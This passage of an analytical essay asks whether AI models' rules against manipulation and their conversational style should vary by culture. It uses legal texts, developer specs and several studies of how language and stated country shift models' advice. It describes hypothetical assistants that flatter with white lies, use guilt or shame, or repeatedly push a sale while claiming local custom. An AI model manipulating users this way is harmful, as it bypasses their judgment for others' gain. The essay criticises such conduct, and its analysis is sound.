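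Article 5 of the EU's AI Act prohibits AI systems from using subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques only if the techniques appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to. In guidelines published in February 2025, the European Commission distinguishes these techniques from lawful persuasion, which is transparent and respects people's autonomy. The tea-shop reply would probably be legal, because pressing someone to accept a budget is unlikely to do significant harm.

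The EU's law defines manipulation by its effect on people's decisions, and Anthropic's test by what people would think if they knew everything. Neither uses a list of phrases. Developers introduce such lists later, when they write training examples and instructions for graders. If all those examples are in English, a company with a single written rule against manipulation can still end up applying English speakers' manners everywhere.

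### Three positions

A developer could use the same rules and style everywhere. One argument for this is that an assistant belongs to no community and so has no local customs to keep. Another is that everyone deserves equal treatment. Users would get used to the assistant's manners, as people get used to a foreign colleague's. Uniform behaviour is also easy to test and predict. This approach depends on users everywhere understanding the style in the same way.

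The developer could instead set both rules and style locally. People who favour this think a community's own norms determine what counts as wrongful influence there, and that a company in California has no standing to overrule them. They have to assume that the community has reasonably settled norms, that outsiders can find out what they are, and that the user accepts them.

Under the mixed position, the prohibition is the same everywhere, but local people judge which words violate it. For example, a model may never use guilt to bypass someone's judgment, but speakers of each language decide which sentences do that. This requires a description of the wrong that doesn't depend on local custom. It also requires evidence from each community, which costs money to collect and won't exist for every language.

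The positions give different answers in three hard cases.

### A white lie that everyone expects

A user has written a poem for an uncle's seventieth birthday and asks the assistant for its opinion. The poem is affectionate but clumsy. In the user's (invented) community, everybody knows that people call every birthday poem wonderful.

An assistant that uses the same style everywhere might call a user's poem "a good first draft". An American may find that encouraging. A user who expects to hear "wonderful" may conclude that the poem is terrible, and the more literal answer would then create a false belief.

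An assistant that follows local rules would say "wonderful", which does no harm at a birthday party. But if the user then decides to pay a printer for 500 copies to sell, and the assistant still says "wonderful", the user may lose money. Defenders of local rules can answer, probably correctly, that the custom covers birthdays and not business. But an assistant has to recognise when a custom stops applying, and the people who follow it may never have had to state its limits.

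Under the mixed position, the answer depends on what the user will believe. Calling the poem "wonderful" doesn't mislead anyone who knows the custom, as long as the poem is only for the party. Once money is involved, the assistant has to give its real assessment, in words that local readers will recognise as serious criticism.

Anthropic is stricter and wants Claude to avoid even white lies. Mowshowitz's *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework* quotes the company's argument that honesty matters even more for Claude than for people, because of its different position and influence in society. Strictness also makes practical sense because an assistant often can't tell whether it is writing to a local, a recent immigrant or a child, whereas an aunt knows whether her nephew grew up with the custom.

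The user loses little under the stricter rule here. The assistant can say that the verse about his boat will touch the uncle, if that is likely to be true. This reply is honest and warm enough for most customs. It would fail only where people would notice that the word "wonderful" was missing.

### Family duty in medical advice

In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) gave language models a dilemma from a user who has had severe anxiety for almost a year. The user's doctor has recommended a therapist, but their family says that a strong person handles such problems alone and that outside help will bring shame if people find out. The user feels they need help and asks what to do.

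An assistant that applies English manners everywhere might answer that the user's health comes first and the decision is theirs alone. This answer protects the user from the family's pressure, but it may be useless to someone who lives with their family and depends on its money.

Under local rules, the assistant might side with the family wherever most people think mental illness should stay private. It could even reproach the user with "Think what this would do to your mother." It would then be repeating the argument that is already keeping the user from treatment. Few defenders of local rules would want this result, but to exclude it they need a reason that doesn't depend on what the majority thinks.

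Under the mixed position, the assistant may discuss the family but may not use guilt or shame to make a choice harder to refuse. One way to check a sentence is to ask whether it would still help a user who felt no guilt make the decision. By this test, the assistant may say "Your brother may have to drive you to the appointments" or advise the user on keeping the therapy confidential, but it may not say "After all your mother has done for you," even in a community where mothers often say it.

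The same check applies when the assistant sides with the doctor. "Your children need you, so how can you refuse the operation?" is also pressure, even if the operation is a good idea. The assistant can instead explain how long recovery takes and who would have to look after the children during that time.

Shame itself is harder to classify. If neighbours really would shun the family, the user may want to consider that, and an assistant that ignored it would be giving poor advice. But bringing it up to frighten the user is pressure. The assistant can avoid guessing by asking how much the neighbours' opinion matters to the user.

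### A user who rejects local custom

Another of Jeripity Venkata's dilemmas comes from a woman who married six months ago. Her husband, supported by both families, expects her to give up her career, but she doesn't want to.

Local rules fail her most clearly, because an assistant that follows her community's norms will side with her husband if most people around her agree with him. Its developer could add an exception for people who reject the norms. But if that exception protects dissenters in every community, whatever the majority thinks, it is a universal rule.

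If the uniform position's style happens to favour personal choice, it works well for this woman and badly for her neighbour, who also wants to keep working but cares more about peace with her in-laws. Telling the neighbour that her career matters and that she owes her in-laws nothing doesn't address what she asked.

The mixed position treats custom as evidence of how a person will take certain words. The person's own statements are better evidence, so they come first. OpenAI's new Spec contains a similar principle. According to KIberblick, a model must distinguish what users have said from what it has inferred about them, and inferred preferences may never override explicit instructions of the same or higher rank. If a woman writes in Hindi that she doesn't want to hear about duty, the model should leave duty out of its advice.

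Most dissenters don't tell the model that they dissent, though. Someone may ask for help with a letter to their father without mentioning that they disagree with everything he stands for. OpenAI's Spec also warns against the opposite mistake, saying in a passage Mowshowitz quotes that a model that "privately decides" what someone really wants undermines their agency. So the model shouldn't assume either that a user shares the local view or that they secretly want to escape it. Until the user says more, the model often has only a language and perhaps a country to go on, and recent studies show that models use these unreliably.

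### What models do with a language or a country

Jeripity Venkata tried to separate the effect of the language from that of the country. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each answered ten dilemmas in up to four versions: in English or the local language, with or without a sentence such as "I am from India." Two other language models scored the 840 answers from 1 (strongly collectivist, putting the group first) to 5 (strongly individualist). These are the averages for all three models:

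| Version of the prompt | Average score |
|---|---|
| English, no country | 4.23 |
| Local language, no country | 3.94 |
| Local language, country stated | 3.74 |
| English, country stated | 3.71 |

Mentioning a country in an English prompt lowered the score by about 0.5 points, and changing only the language lowered it by about 0.3. Much of the language effect came from Hindi, which averaged 3.15 when no country was mentioned, compared with 3.90 to 4.17 for the other languages. Perhaps the models treat Hindi as a sign that the user is Indian, whereas a Spanish speaker could come from any of twenty countries. Spanish prompts averaged 4.05 on their own and 3.52 when the user mentioned Mexico. But Japanese also points to a single country, and its effect was much smaller than Hindi's.

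The scoring models' input included each user's supposed country, which could have influenced the scores. The Nigerian results suggest that the effect was small. Those prompts were in English, so they were identical to the baseline prompts apart from the country, and their average score was 4.17, compared with 4.23 for the baseline.

The effect of language also depended on the model. When prompts in both languages stated the country, switching from English to the local language made Claude's advice about 0.14 points more collectivist and Gemini's about 0.14 points more individualist. GPT-5.4 showed no significant change. A developer who relied on language to bring out local values could therefore have got opposite results from Claude and Gemini. But the shifts were small and based on ten machine-translated dilemmas, and the two scoring models agreed only moderately (a correlation of 0.58).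 Newer models have replaced all three of the models tested.

Jeripity Venkata also concludes that the models are more individualist than people in most of the countries, and that they apply an outdated stereotype to Japan. The evidence for these conclusions is weaker. The audit converts answers from the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about their beliefs, to the same 1 to 5 scale as the models' scores. Japan scores exactly 5.00 on attitudes to divorce. Under the paper's formula, that would require every Japanese respondent to have chosen the most extreme answer. More likely, the calculation gave the most extreme country a 5, in which case the survey scores and the models' scores aren't in the same units.

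### Asking a model to play a native speaker

Developers sometimes ask a model to answer in English as a native speaker of another language would. Won and Hu (2026), in *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*, tested whether this produces the same advice as prompting it in that language. They translated 600 questions about work, friends, relationships and family from an English-language advice forum into 12 languages and gave them to eight models. In one task, the models had to choose between confronting the other person, withdrawing, and a less direct approach such as mediation or compromise.

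| How the model answered | Confront | Less direct approach | Withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| In English, as itself | 34.1% | 52.0% | 13.9% |
| In the other language | 28.8% | 57.6% | 13.5% |
| In English, as a native speaker | 32.3% | 53.4% | 14.3% |

Playing a native speaker reduced confrontation only about a third as much as actually using the language did. In written advice, the "native speakers" used more friendly and positive words than answers in the language itself, but paid less attention to the other person's feelings and gave less practical help. When one user complained that her boyfriend always answers criticism with "I didn't mean to", GPT-5.5's Korean answer, translated back, included the hope that he wouldn't hear her feedback as an attack. Its imitation of a Korean speaker told him that unless he changed, "we're not solving anything".

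Won and Hu's study shows that two common ways of adapting a model produce different answers, but it doesn't show which is right. They didn't compare either version with advice from Korean speakers, so we can't conclude that the Korean answer is more authentic. The questions also came from an English forum, and Won and Hu warn against treating the results as facts about any community.

### Comparing answers with values surveys

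Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, compared GPT-4o mini with people more directly. They gave the model questions from two large surveys about whether actions such as divorce or cheating on taxes can be justified, and compared its average answers with those of the people surveyed. The model answered each question ten times on a scale from 1 to 10, in the languages that the surveys had used in each country.

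The model's answers varied with language, but they matched people's views best in English-speaking and Western European countries. Differences between Western countries and the rest of the world tended to be smaller in the model's answers than in people's. The model condemned tax evasion and bribery almost equally in every language, while its answers about political violence varied more between countries than people's did.

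A model can therefore give different answers in different languages without matching the people who speak them. The study used one older model, and the surveys asked about public morals, not about pressure or white lies. *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms* (Hu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) also found no stable link between language and culture. The researchers gave an American and a Chinese model psychological tasks on which East Asians and North Americans tend to differ. Switching between English and Chinese sometimes produced the opposite of the human pattern.

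Language is still a good reason to adapt some things. A Korean reply needs Korean verb endings, and a refusal has to sound like a refusal to Korean readers. But if a developer also lets the language decide how much weight to give a user's parents, they are relying on an effect that differs between models, and nobody has checked whether it matches the users. Stating a country has a stronger effect, which isn't always welcome. For example, someone who mentions India to get the right tax rules hasn't asked for more deference to the family.

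### Relativism and the charge of Anglo bias

A relativist might object that no outsider can say what counts as manipulation in another community. This is partly right, since a developer who has never heard of *taarof* should not call it manipulation. But "outsiders should respect every community's norms" is itself a rule for everyone, so a relativist can't consistently use it to show that there are no such rules. Members of the same community also disagree with each other, as when a woman wants to keep her job and her husband wants her to leave it.

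A more serious objection is that the "fixed" prohibition is itself Anglo. A rule that protects each person's own decision may export the English norm of autonomy that Wierzbicka described. Jeripity Venkata's audit gives this objection some support. One of its scoring models rated how strongly current models' advice favoured personal autonomy, and the average was about 4.6 out of 5.

The objection succeeds against a rule that people must decide alone, but is less successful against a rule that nobody may bypass the judgment of those who decide. Suppose a family meets to choose a treatment for a grandmother, who is happy to leave the choice to them. An assistant that gives them a false survival rate has manipulated the family, although no individual was deciding alone. The EU's law similarly covers groups as well as individuals. The grandmother is also using her judgment when she trusts her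 family to choose, and an assistant that kept urging her to decide for herself would be pressuring her.

Even with this reply, the prohibition still depends partly on local values. Someone has to decide whether an appeal to shame, a parent's wish or a religious duty gives a person a reason or bypasses their reasoning, and people will disagree. Letting users say what matters to them settles many of these cases, but it favours the individual. The mixed position makes that preference explicit, even though some families will dislike it.

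### Stereotypes and loopholes

Any local adaptation risks treating users as typical members of a group. The local position carries the most risk of the three because it takes its rules from the group. The mixed position reduces the risk if the developer uses local evidence only to predict how people will understand certain words, not to assume what a user values. When the model knows only the user's language, it can start with the politeness used between strangers and drop any custom the user doesn't adopt.

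Companies could also use custom as an excuse. For example, a firm that sells a language course through an AI assistant could have the assistant offer it five times, then answer complaints by saying that insisting is good manners in the users' country. The assistant may accept this claim even if it is false, since Arif and colleagues found that models often accept false statements about a country's norms. If the firm built the assistant itself, OpenAI's limits on localisation don't bind the firm.

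The firm's claim is testable, because pressure, unlike a courteous ritual, also works on people who don't want what is on offer. The firm, or preferably a regulator or independent researcher, could ask users beforehand whether they want the course and then randomly give them one offer or five. The repeated offers should contain no new information. These are two invented results:

| Users | Buy after one offer | Buy after five, if it is a courtesy | Buy after five, if it is pressure |
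|---|---|---|---|
| Wanted the course | 60% | 80% | 80% |
| Did not want it | 2% | 2% | 14% |

Total sales would rise in both cases, so researchers can't answer the question from total sales alone. They can answer it from the second row, because users who didn't want the course have learned nothing new about it that would explain why seven times as many buy it. Some may have changed their minds for other reasons, so the researchers should also check how many cancel within a month.

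Local speakers with no stake in the sales should be the ones to say whether a custom exists, whether it extends to sellers, and whether a sincere refusal normally ends the ritual.

For many small languages, nobody will do this work soon, so one set of rules worldwide is the better fallback, provided the rules are cautious. An assistant that offers once, accepts the first refusal and states its criticisms plainly but politely may seem a little cold to people who expect a host to insist. But they can ask for the offer again, which is easier than getting out of a purchase they never wanted.
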